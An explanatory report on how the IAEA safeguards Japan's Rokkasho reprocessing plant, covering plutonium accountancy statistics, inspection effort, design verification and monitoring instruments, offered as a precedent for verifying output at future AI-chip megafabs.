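# Safeguarding very large facilities: the Rokkasho reprocessing plant as a precedent for chip megafabs

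## Background: the Rokkasho plant, the megafab and how inspection is measured

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), owned by the country's nuclear utilities and other nuclear firms, has been building it since 1993 to recover plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Because the plutonium can be used in bombs as well as reactors, the plant is inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear energy is used peacefully. It is the largest inspection task the agency has taken on.

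The plant matters to AI policy as a precedent. If governments agree to limit or monitor the most advanced AI chips, inspectors may have to verify the output of very large chip factories that run day and night and whose owners guard their trade secrets closely. Rokkasho is one of the few places where anyone has worked out in detail how to inspect a site on that scale.

### The plant and its long delay

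The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines reprocessing as the separation of nuclear material from the fission products in irradiated fuel. Fission products are the intensely radioactive fragments that remain when atoms split. Operators chop the fuel rods into short pieces, dissolve them in nitric acid and use a solvent to draw the uranium and plutonium out of the solution. They then turn the remaining liquid waste into glass in a melting furnace, a step called vitrification. At Rokkasho the plutonium ends up as a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides (MOX), and JNFL is building a second factory on the site to make that powder into fresh fuel.

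At full capacity the plant would process up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and extract about eight tonnes of plutonium, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. In its current operating plan, JNFL assumes that 400 tonnes of fuel will yield 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, which would scale to 6.4 tonnes at full capacity. The yield depends on the fuel used. The calculations below use the eight-tonne figure.

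JNFL originally meant to finish the plant in 1997, but equipment trouble caused the first delays. In 2006 the company began test runs with real spent fuel. These runs, which Suzuki (2023) dates to 2006–2008 in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, exposed technical problems with vitrification. Furnace trouble stopped the tests for about three and a half years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, Japan set up a new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. In December 2013 the regulator introduced far stricter rules for plants like Rokkasho, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. JNFL has since been trying to show that the plant, which it had largely designed long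 before, meets these rules. The regulator finished reviewing the basic design in 2020 and moved on to the detailed design. One cause of the slow pace was that the regulator wanted a full review of the "ground model" behind the plant's earthquake-resistant design, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, noted in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

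JNFL has now postponed completion 27 times. At the latest postponement, in August 2024, its president set a target of "during fiscal year 2026" (World Nuclear News, *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*, 2024). Japan's fiscal year 2026 ends on 31 March 2027, and that was still the official date in May 2026. The governor of Aomori told reporters that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government's spokesman insisted that the deadline stood. Judging by the milestones, the governor is more likely to be right. JNFL had promised to finish explaining its design to the regulator by November 2025 and to have approval by March 2026, and it missed both dates. At the end of April, 26 of some 700 items remained, according to Jiji Press, and JNFL hoped to get through them by June. The utilities have lent the project about 120 staff, according to JAIF, Japan's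 nuclear industry association. JNFL also wants to declare the plant complete before proving that the furnace works, and it is uncertain whether the regulator will allow that.

Even after the plant is completed, JNFL does not plan to start cutting up fuel until the latter half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) at the earliest, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). The panel's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that JNFL expects to process 70 tonnes of fuel and extract 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in those first months, and to reach 400 tonnes of fuel a year, half the design capacity, in fiscal 2030. The national plan for reprocessing spent fuel, on which the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) gave its views in March, uses the same schedule.

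As of October 2026, the plant has handled real fuel only in tests and has not started commercial operation. Anyone who borrows its safeguards system should therefore expect one that inspectors have used during test runs, but not yet through a year of production at 800 tonnes.

### What the inspectors are looking for

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that states do not use declared nuclear material and plants for weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must accept them on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so Japan could not have left Rokkasho out. At every safeguarded plant, the operator measures its material and keeps the accounts, the state sends reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA checks both against its own measurements and observations. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and sensors to preserve "continuity of knowledge",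 unbroken evidence that something they verified has not changed since. Without it, they would have to measure everything again on each visit.

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity to set how much missing material should count as a failure. It is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, which for plutonium is 8 kg. This figure allows for losses in making weapon parts, so it differs from a critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction. Eight tonnes of plutonium a year is a thousand significant quantities, or nearly three a day.

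The other half of the goal is timeliness, meaning how soon inspectors must detect a diversion. It is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal bomb components. The IAEA puts this at one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and MOX, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. It deliberately keeps these estimates short by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and by leaving out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. The agency's traditional detection goals, which follow from these estimates, are three months for plutonium in spent fuel and one month for separated plutonium. Because a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel, the inspectors' deadline drops from three months to one as the material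 is processed.

A state could take 8 kg of plutonium in a single action, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or a few grams at a time until they add up to 8 kg, which it calls protracted diversion. Inspectors have to be able to detect both, even when the state tries to hide them. The agency's list of concealment methods, few of which are specific to plutonium, includes falsifying records, tampering with cameras and seals, substituting dummy items, obstructing inspectors' access, and borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection.

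### Counting items and measuring bulk material

In an item facility, all the nuclear material stays in discrete, identifiable units that nobody opens or alters on site. Most power reactors are item facilities, so an inspector can count the fuel assemblies, read their identification numbers and check that they are intact. In a bulk-handling facility, the material is loose, as liquid, powder or gas, so the inspector has to measure it.

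Rokkasho is a bulk-handling facility. Fuel arrives as numbered assemblies and plutonium leaves in countable containers, but in between, the operator chops up the assemblies and dissolves them. The plutonium is then in solution in a tank, and inspectors have no numbered items to count.

For a bulk plant the central figure in the accounts is material unaccounted for, or MUF. An operator works it out for a defined area over a defined period, usually a year, between two stocktakings:

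MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the records. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should then have 600 kg. If the measured stock at the end of the year is 560 kg, MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

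In an item facility, any figure other than zero would point to a problem, even if only a bookkeeping mistake. In a bulk plant, 40 kg may not indicate a problem, because every measurement of volume and concentration carries an error and some plutonium stays behind as hold-up, the residue in pipes, filters and equipment, which operators mostly estimate from models. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance, which is 80 kg on a throughput of 8,000 kg. The agency set the 1% value in the 1970s from operating experience and regards it as achievable in normal operation.

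This measurement error, equal to ten bombs' worth of plutonium, makes small losses hard to detect. Inspectors start from the hypothesis that nothing is missing and raise an alarm only if the material unaccounted for (MUF) is too large for chance to explain. Because each false alarm sets off an investigation, they keep the false-alarm probability low, typically around 1%. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the alarm threshold is about 186 kg. If the state removes 8 kg, or one significant quantity, over the year, the chance of an alarm rises only from 1% to about 1.3%. A yearly balance alone is therefore close to useless for detecting a loss of that size at a plant as large as this.

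One response is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed inventory data up to date and shares them with the IAEA. Inspectors can then draw up a material balance every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running. Some of the plutonium is always inside equipment where nobody can measure it directly, so the method also needs documented estimates of that amount, each with its own uncertainty.

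### Counting inspection effort

The IAEA measures routine inspection in person-days. One person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for at most eight hours in total. Two inspectors who visit a reactor on the same day use two person-days, even if they stay less than eight hours. The eight-hour limit matters most at plants that run around the clock. Keeping one position filled on every shift (a continuous post) takes three person-days every 24 hours, or 1,095 a year, and one inspector can supply only a fraction of that.

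Person-days of inspection do not include travel, laboratory work away from the plant or data analysis in Vienna, all of which cost money. The IAEA also counts calendar-days in the field for verification, a broader measure that includes some visits other than inspections, so a comparison that mixes the two units will be wrong. The agency uses the term "continuous inspection" for activities that maintain its knowledge of a plant's stocks and flows without a break, which may or may not require inspectors to be present all the time.

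### The megafab

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Here, "megafab" means a site with dozens of EUV scanners, though companies' own size labels vary. An EUV scanner is a lithography machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer with extreme-ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is short enough to print the finest layers of a modern chip. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these scanners. Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A wafer goes through these steps dozens of times over several months, with older scanners printing the coarser layers. It travels between machines in a sealed pod that holds up to 25 wafers, usually on an overhead track,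 while the factory's software logs each step. The finished wafer is then cut into chips and packaged, often at another site.

Parties to an AI agreement might want to verify a megafab's output because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of advanced chips, both to train and to run. If a government promised to limit or declare its computing power, other governments would want to know how many of these chips it had. Chips are hard to count once they are sold, because buyers spread them over many data centres and can resell them. Few sites in the world can make them, so production looks like a natural place to start counting. However, the same production lines can also make processors for phones and laptops, which an AI agreement would have little reason to restrict, so inspectors would need a way to tell the products apart.

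No international agreement in force in October 2026 provides for inspectors to enter a chip fab and verify what it makes, though researchers have proposed such inspections. National export controls restrict who may buy EUV scanners and advanced chips, but they give no international body a right of entry. The IAEA could not inspect fabs under its existing mandate either. Its Statute allows it to apply safeguards, when a state asks, to any of that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy", which do not include making chips. An inspection agency for fabs would need its own legal basis, and its founders would have to decide how many missing chips are significant and how quickly inspectors must detect the loss.

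## Judging when periodic visits are not enough

The IAEA can inspect a power reactor by visiting every few months because the fuel assemblies will still be there to count, but that would not have worked at Rokkasho. Inspectors look for the same 8 kg of plutonium at every plant, while the error in the accounts grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through. At Rokkasho's full capacity, the error over a year is ten times the 8 kg, and sending more inspectors to the yearly stocktaking would not reduce it. Inspectors have to close the accounts much more often, and they also need evidence from outside the accounts.

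### How large a loss must be before inspectors can detect it

To close a balance, the operator needs measurements from several points in the plant. At Rokkasho, JNFL makes its first accurate measurement in the input accountability tank, where it measures the volume of the dissolved fuel and takes samples to find the plutonium concentration. It does the same in an output vessel after purifying the plutonium. Some plutonium also leaves in waste, such as the leached hulls, the pieces of metal cladding that remain after the fuel has dissolved. The rest is stock, in tanks, pipes, process columns and powder containers. All these figures go into the calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF).

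The IAEA's 1% figure for the combined error in these measurements dates back to at least 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, takes it from a 1987 IAEA report by J. E. Lovett. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that Marvin Miller of MIT used the same figure in 1990 and that the IAEA still expected it in 2001. Real plants may do worse. IAEA officials acknowledged in the early 1990s that biases in solution measurements (readings consistently too high or too low) persisted at more than 1%, ten times the target. A 1987 analysis predicted a much smaller error for THORP, a British plant of similar size. It put the error at only 6.7 kg in a yearly balance drawn up after a washout of the equipment, though this was a design target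 that THORP would not necessarily achieve.

At Rokkasho's full capacity, 1% is 80 kg of plutonium a year. How much would a state have to take before inspectors noticed? A group of outside experts that advises the IAEA recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95%, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trip that alarm only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be larger by another 1.645 standard deviations. The two steps add up to about 3.3:

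3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

Even if the state took 80 kg, the chance of an alarm would be only about 26%.

Published figures for the detectable loss differ a little because they are based on different amounts of plutonium in the fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment assumes 0.8%, which gives an uncertainty of 64 kg and a detectable loss of 211 kg. Kuperman and colleagues give a detectable loss of 246 kg. Better instruments alone would not reduce the detectable loss to one significant quantity. In the Office's example, measurements five times as precise would still leave it at about five.

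### What shorter balances can and cannot do

About 667 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each month. If the operator closes the balance monthly, a 1% error is 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable loss falls to 22 kg. This is a twelfth of the yearly figure, but still enough for nearly three bombs.

By the same arithmetic, inspectors have to close the accounts before more than about 242 kg of plutonium has gone through, because at that throughput an 8 kg loss is 3.3 times the measurement error. The table shows how often that would be at three plants, assuming that plutonium makes up 1% of the fuel and that the measurement error is 1% at all of them.

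| Plant | Fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Detectable loss, yearly balance | Detectable loss, monthly balance | Time for 242 kg to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 t | 300 kg | 10 kg | 0.8 kg | about 10 months |
| Tokai | 100 t | 1,000 kg | 33 kg | 2.8 kg | about 3 months |
| Rokkasho | 800 t | 8,000 kg | 264 kg | 22 kg | about 11 days |

A yearly balance was nearly enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity at Karlsruhe, and a monthly balance was enough at Tokai, at least on paper, but neither is enough at Rokkasho. The 11-day limit also holds only if the plant runs evenly all year. If it does a year's work in about 200 days, a common rule of thumb for such plants, the limit is six days.

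Short balances work much better against sudden losses than against slow ones. If a state removes 25 kg in one week, a yearly balance has only a 9% chance of raising the alarm, while a monthly balance has a 98% chance. If the state instead removes about 2 kg a month, the chance of an alarm in any one month is about 9%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Over the year, the inspectors would have a 68% chance of at least one alarm, but twelve months with nothing missing would still give them a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. They could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then they would miss more real losses.

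They can also add up the monthly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out, and after twelve months the combined error is about 23 kg, which gives a detectable loss of 76 kg. If every month has the same bias, the errors don't cancel and the detectable loss is again 264 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error. At Karlsruhe, for example, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis, so the plutonium in undissolved particles never entered the accounts. More frequent balances don't correct an error like that. Statisticians can also test the running total for a trend. Page's test, for example, checks whether the total is drifting away from zero faster than chance would explain. No test is best for every pattern of theft, and all depend on the quality of the measurements.

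According to a 1982 IAEA report on trials at Tokai, inspectors never need both speed and high precision at once. An operator hiding a sudden diversion has to falsify its figures grossly, so inspectors must check quickly but need not be very precise. Hiding a slow diversion takes only small falsifications, which inspectors must be precise to catch, but they have more time.

Near-real-time accountancy is also limited because shortening the balance period reduces the error in the throughput but not the error in the stock. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that THORP could have almost 600 kg of plutonium in process, and that more than 80% of it might be in tanks where the operator could measure it directly. If the operator had to estimate the other 120 kg and was wrong by 5%, the accounts would be out by 6 kg. THORP's designers hoped to determine the stock to within 2 kg. If Rokkasho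 achieved that at the beginning and end of a ten-day balance, the detectable loss would rise from 7 kg to about 12 kg. Published estimates from the 1980s were higher still. One study put the limit for near-real-time accountancy at 17 kg for a sudden diversion and 24 kg for a slow one, and another put it at 15 to 30 kg, although some specialists thought 8 kg might be achievable for sudden losses.

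The method also depends on an honest baseline, because inspectors compare each new result with those from a period in which they are confident that nobody took anything. An operator planning a diversion could add and remove material at random during that period to make the plant's normal fluctuations look larger than they are. The IAEA planned to compare suspiciously large fluctuations with those at similar plants, but very few such plants exist.

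### From Karlsruhe to Rokkasho

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The plant processed fuel in short campaigns, so inspectors could leave when a campaign ended. Ehinger and Johnson's review for the US Department of Energy, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), describes how inspectors lived near the plant during two campaigns, came in for the important measurements and wrote down readings from the operator's own instruments.

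The Karlsruhe plant in Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, was small but ran continuously, so the IAEA had inspectors on duty or on call 24 hours a day, seven days a week. In a continuous process, the solution in an accountability tank soon moves on, and nobody can measure it there again. An inspector who wants an independent reading has to be present, or have an instrument in place, at the right moment. Measurement error can hardly have been the reason for the constant coverage, since even a yearly balance could almost detect 8 kg. Karlsruhe was easy to follow because its instruments drew their readings on strips of paper, which showed an inspector at a glance what the plant was doing. The inspectors copied out the records of 25 tanks by hand.

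The Tokai plant in Japan began operating in 1978 and processed about 100 tonnes a year. The IAEA posted one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running, and sent more inspectors each month to verify the stock. The agency studied near-real-time accountancy there from 1978 but did not introduce it until 1991. Inspectors found the software awkward, and a bigger problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to work out what an alarm means.

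The IAEA had only these two plants to build on when it began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, and the new plant had eight times Tokai's capacity. Several engineers who had worked on the agency's Rokkasho project helped write *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007). It explains that a 30-day balance had been enough to meet the one-month deadline at earlier plants, but looked unable to detect one significant quantity at Rokkasho. The agency therefore chose to draw up a balance every seven to ten days, close to the six to eleven days that the simple calculation gives.

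Ehinger and Johnson give a more practical reason for the same change. Rokkasho's automatic system can take samples from only a few vessels at a time, so inspectors could not have collected enough random samples at a monthly stocktaking to verify the whole inventory. They check the inventory about every ten days instead, so they need fewer samples each time.

Each of these checks requires the operator to state how much plutonium is in every part of the plant at a single agreed moment, while the plant is running. JNFL schedules that moment for when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can verify. It cannot directly measure the plutonium in the extraction columns, where solvent draws plutonium out of the acid, or in the evaporator that concentrates the solution, so it built scale models of both and derived formulas from them to estimate the amounts. Even after extensive planning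 and simulation, the sampling system was not flexible enough to give the IAEA the simultaneous samples it wanted.

### Showing that the plant ran as declared

More frequent balances narrowed the gap but did not close it. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was "always recognized" that the available measurements were neither sensitive nor reliable enough to detect, statistically, the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant of this size. The IAEA therefore added measures, under the heading "Operations as Declared", to show that the plant did what its operator said it did, which is easier to check than whether 8 kg is missing from 8 tonnes.

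Cameras and radiation detectors follow material through selected passages, and installed instruments follow the solution from tank to tank. Inspectors take samples at random, visit parts of the plant at short notice and can ask to see selected operating records. JNFL declares which by-products it expects in each waste stream, including neptunium, americium and curium. If inspectors find a different mixture, they have reason to think that the plant did not run as declared. Ehinger and Johnson describe the instruments at length but consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. Durst and colleagues note that this scheme requires inspectors to be on site at all times.

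These measures add to the accounts because a state that wants to take plutonium has to move it physically, along with a lot of liquid if it has not yet been concentrated. By Lovett's estimates, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, 8 kg of plutonium is contained in about 4,000 litres of solution from the dissolver, 800 litres from the last extraction cycle, or 30 to 40 litres of concentrated liquor from the evaporator. In the early stages the solution is also intensely radioactive. The state would need a hidden pipe or some other shielded route out of the process area. It would also have to replace the missing solution with a similar volume containing little plutonium, so that the tank levels still agreed, and produce records, samples and waste that fitted the false story.

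For this reason inspectors study the plant's design and check it during construction, before radiation makes many areas inaccessible. But the shielding of a large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 penetrations for pipes and cables, and IAEA experts admit that no inspection can completely rule out hidden features. Even so, a state diverting plutonium has to defeat several independent checks at once, and keep defeating them for months if it takes the material slowly.

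### The dispute over whether Rokkasho can be safeguarded

Critics think this is inadequate. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the usual discrepancies at 0.5 to 1% of throughput, which is half to one significant quantity a year for a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel annually. Some commercial plants are ten times as large. He concludes that a state with such a plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it.

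Cochran also objects to the goals themselves. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so a state could finish making its bomb parts before a one-month deadline passed. Even the shorter conversion times would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure. He would also cut the significant quantity for plutonium to 1 kg, about an eighth of its present value. If he is right about that, the accounting at Rokkasho falls much further short than the IAEA's own figures imply. On the simple calculation above, inspectors would need to draw up a balance about every day and a half.

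Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004), published two years before the tests with spent fuel began, claimed more broadly that the safeguards at Rokkasho would be unable to detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium each year. In the academic literature, Kuperman and colleagues doubt that near-real-time accountancy can work as well as its supporters hope, because a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Weekly inventories would leave no time for production, so the operator has to rely on less certain measurements of material still in process. Kuperman and colleagues consider cameras and seals useful but no substitute for good accounts, because much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that neither can cover.

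They also accuse the IAEA of lowering its standard to what its instruments could measure. For years the agency aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger, which at Rokkasho would have meant 264 kg. This describes the old goal fairly, but the IAEA had already abandoned it by the time of this criticism. Its 1991 criteria no longer mention the goal, though dropping it did not improve the measurements.

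In the early 1990s, before these papers were written, IAEA officials maintained that large reprocessing plants were "safeguardable". They were counting on near-real-time accountancy and other statistical methods to reduce the uncertainty, and said that none of the known problems had prevented inspectors from reaching their goals at existing plants. They also conceded that the safeguards needed improvement to be technically credible. The Office of Technology Assessment took a middle position. It thought that judging the whole system by measurement precision alone would underestimate it, but that the contribution of the other measures was very hard to quantify. It also observed that the IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard a plant like Rokkasho.

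Ehinger and Johnson concede the critics' main point about the accounts, so the remaining disagreement is over how much the other measures are worth. Cochran's calculation shows that a state could take 8 kg in a month without leaving a clear trace in the books. His phrase "without detection" goes further, because the state would also have to get the plutonium past the monitoring system and the inspectors. But the IAEA cannot say there is a 95% chance that these measures together would detect the diversion, either. A negotiator can reasonably say that the Rokkasho system makes diversion difficult and risky, but not that it can find a missing 8 kg by measurement. The system has not yet had its real test, a year of production at full capacity.

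### Three questions for any plant

The history of these plants suggests three questions for judging whether periodic visits are enough: do inspectors count the controlled thing or measure it, how fast does it flow through the plant, and how soon must they detect a loss?

If they measure it, they can calculate the longest useful interval between balances:

T = S / (3.3 × u × F)

S is the smallest loss that matters, u is the measurement error as a fraction of throughput, and F is the daily flow. For Rokkasho, S is 8 kg, u is 0.01 and F is about 22 kg a day, so T is 11 days. The formula leaves out the error in measuring the stock, so it is optimistic for short intervals. Inspectors then compare T with the deadline for finding a loss and use the shorter. At Rokkasho that is T, which is not much longer than the week a full stocktaking takes. Inspectors therefore cannot stop the plant for every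 balance and have to work while it runs.

At Karlsruhe, T was about ten months, so the one-month deadline determined how often to close the accounts. Yet the IAEA kept inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. Periodic visits are therefore enough only if the interval is long and inspectors can verify, when they arrive, what came in and went out while they were away. If the flow never stops and leaves nothing they can check afterwards, they need a person or a trustworthy instrument there all the time.

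If inspectors count the controlled items, an accurate count has no measurement error and T no longer sets a limit. A larger plant means more counting, but the same method can still reveal one missing item out of ten thousand. Periodic visits suit a power reactor because its fuel stays in the core or the storage pond for a long time and the deadline for spent fuel is three months. They work less well at a factory that ships countable goods every day, as a chip fab does, because the goods have gone by the time the inspectors return. The inspectors can then verify the number only if a reliable person or device recorded each item as it left.

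## Designing the instruments into the plant

Inspectors at a reprocessing plant cannot add a gauge to a tank whenever they need one. The tanks stand in cells, concrete rooms that nobody can normally enter once spent fuel has been through them, so the gauge, its cable and the hole in the wall have to be in the drawings before construction. The IAEA saw Rokkasho's drawings early but had not yet decided what it needed, and this caused several of the most expensive problems.

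### Seven recommendations and a project office

When Japan decided to build the plant, many people abroad doubted that the IAEA could safeguard it. The Japanese government therefore paid much of the cost of a forum on the problem, known as LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). Between 1988 and 1992 it brought together more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, along with officials of the IAEA and the European Commission. They held 19 sessions, according to Kurihara, in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*, and delivered their report in May 1992. Ehinger and Johnson summarise the recommendations under seven headings:

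1. The operator should submit design information early, and inspectors should keep verifying it throughout the plant's life.
2. Near-real-time accountancy is necessary to meet the deadlines, along with better measurements and unattended monitoring of the process.
3. Inspectors should use their own cameras and seals wherever possible, with two independent layers where material would be hard to reach and measure again.
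4. Inspectors should preferably have their own instruments too. Where money or space is short they may use the operator's, if they can authenticate the data, meaning show that the data come from the stated source and that nobody has altered them.
5. Computers should collect and evaluate the data, and inspectors should have access to the operator's accounting system.
6. The inspectors should have a laboratory on the site.
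7. The IAEA, the state and the operator should keep working out what further research they need.

Johnson and Ehinger's companion paper, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010), says the forum influenced the safeguards much more than the plant. The forum also underestimated the cost and difficulty of some of its measures, especially sharing instruments.

In 1991, while the forum was still meeting, the IAEA set up a project office to design the safeguards and have them ready as construction progressed. In its final stage the team had about 35 members from across the agency, including its laboratory near Vienna, as well as consultants and specialists on loan from five governments. JNFL also lent an expert to work with the team in Vienna, which made communication with Japan much easier. The IAEA's staff changes continually, and the office had five heads in fifteen years. Ehinger and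 Johnson describe how hard it is to keep negotiations with an operator consistent over the life of such a project.

### Checking the plant against its drawings

Design information verification means checking that a plant has been built as declared. Inspectors look for pipes, openings or equipment that could serve an undeclared purpose, and they learn what their instruments will be measuring. In the 1970s an operator didn't have to send the IAEA its design information until six months before opening, by which time the plant was complete and the agency had to fit its equipment around it. JNFL provided preliminary information far earlier, so inspectors could visit the site and plan their work before much of the plant was built.

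The IAEA's general guide for designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, describes such visits. Inspectors photograph the concrete as builders pour it, measure rooms, trace pipes and note every penetration through the shielding. They may use ground-penetrating radar to look for hidden structures and endoscopes to find branches in pipes they cannot reach.

Nobody could check all of Rokkasho in this way. The project office ranked the design features by their importance to safeguards, and the share it verified ranged from every feature in the top category to a small random sample in the bottom one. Drawings that JNFL considered too sensitive to leave the site could stay there in a room under both IAEA and Japanese seals. Inspectors could often verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching tests or examining the equipment around it.

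An inspector who has checked a cell needs to know that nobody has altered it since. Inspectors therefore rechecked randomly chosen cells just before the builders closed them for good. At the project office's request, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner that records a room in three dimensions. Inspectors can scan the room again later, and the software marks any difference in red. But the scanner was not suitable for rooms that had since become contaminated, and in 2009 Ehinger and Johnson listed an adapted version as still needed. They also admit that efforts to preserve continuity of knowledge about the design did not always succeed.

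The most laborious part of the verification was calibrating the tanks. Inspectors cannot see into a tank of dissolved fuel, so they work out its volume from pressure. A thin tube, the dip tube, runs down almost to the bottom, and a steady stream of air bubbles out of the end. The air has to push against the weight of the liquid above, so its pressure depends on the depth:

p = ρgh

Here p is the air pressure in the tube minus the pressure in the space at the top of the tank, ρ is the liquid's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the depth of the tube's end below the surface. Engineers get the density from a second tube that ends a known distance higher, because the difference between the two pressures depends only on that distance and the density. To convert depth into volume, they add liquid in measured amounts and record the pressure after each addition. The resulting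 curve accounts for the tank's exact shape and the space taken up by anything inside it.

JNFL had hundreds of vessels to calibrate. After reviewing the design, the IAEA concluded that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards and divided these into three grades. For the least important, it derived its own equations from JNFL's calibration data. For the middle grade, inspectors watched at least one complete filling and recorded the data independently. For the most important vessels, they fully inspected three fillings.

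Calibrating the tanks was slow, and engineers often had to set up measuring equipment inside cells that they would later seal. Anyone who recalibrates those tanks will have to add the liquid from outside the cells, often through different pipes, so the new results may not be strictly comparable with the old. Ehinger and Johnson recommend installing permanent calibration equipment at the start and using it for both the first calibration and later ones.

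### From the fuel ponds to the plutonium store

Most instruments at Rokkasho are unattended systems, which record data with no inspector present. Some measure the amount of nuclear material. Others show only that something has passed or that nothing has moved, which lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement.

Spent fuel arrives in shielded casks, and the operator unloads it under water. Six underwater cameras in the unloading bays show whether the casks leave empty and whether anyone is shielding the radiation detectors. The detectors, eight for neutrons and eight for gamma rays, stand along the canals that lead to the storage ponds. Their arrangement shows which way an object is moving. They can also distinguish fuel, which emits both kinds of radiation, from used reactor parts, which emit only gamma rays. Twelve more cameras cover the ponds from above.

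The fuel moves from the ponds to the cells where a machine cuts it up. Four units, each combining a camera with radiation detectors, sit in cylindrical inserts through the cell walls. Technicians can service them without entering the cell, and the shielding protects the electronics from much of the radiation. The units follow each assembly to the cutting machine, and JNFL's own cameras let inspectors read its identification number before the machine cuts up the assembly and it can no longer be tracked as a single item.

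The leftover cladding, or hulls, still holds a little plutonium. Inspectors cannot easily measure it directly, so they count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and estimate the plutonium by proportion:

plutonium in the hulls = curium in the hulls × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

The inspectors' laboratory measures the ratio in a sample from the input tank. The method assumes the residue in the hulls has the same ratio as the dissolved fuel, an assumption specialists were still debating in 2009. If the residue's true ratio is 20% higher, the plutonium estimate is about 17% too low. Ehinger and Johnson therefore call the result "semi-quantitative".

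Once the fuel is in solution, inspectors depend mainly on pressure measurements. On the 12 most important vessels, the inspectorates have their own high-precision gauges, connected directly to the dip tubes. During commissioning, these gauges measured volume to within 0.05%. A constant error of that size at the input tank would still amount to 4 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity, half a significant quantity. For 80 less important vessels, the inspectors copy the signal from JNFL's ordinary industrial gauges.

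Software compares each filling and emptying with the normal pattern for that vessel and raises an alarm if they differ. It also compares the volume that left one tank with the volume that arrived in the next. This is a strong check against diversion of liquid. But a pressure gauge cannot measure how much plutonium the liquid contains, so inspectors still need samples to detect a substituted solution.

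At the end of the process, microwave heating turns the solution into MOX powder inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through fitted gloves. Powder has no liquid level to measure, so 142 neutron detectors cover the production lines. Each detector picks up neutrons from several boxes at once. Software works out how many came from each box and converts the result into a mass of plutonium, using the composition of the solution that went in. JNFL adjusted the calibration during test runs by introducing known amounts of plutonium. Inspectors use the system to measure the stock at regular inventory checks and to track the powder's movement continuously. At the yearly stocktaking, they also use it to check whether JNFL has emptied the boxes.

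JNFL packs the powder into cans and puts three cans into each canister. At this step the bulk material becomes countable items again, and the inspectors measure them thoroughly. A scale accurate to within 0.042% weighs each canister empty and then full, while a camera reads its number. Neutron counters measure the plutonium, with a correction for moisture, and three gamma-ray detectors check the operator's figures for its isotopic composition.

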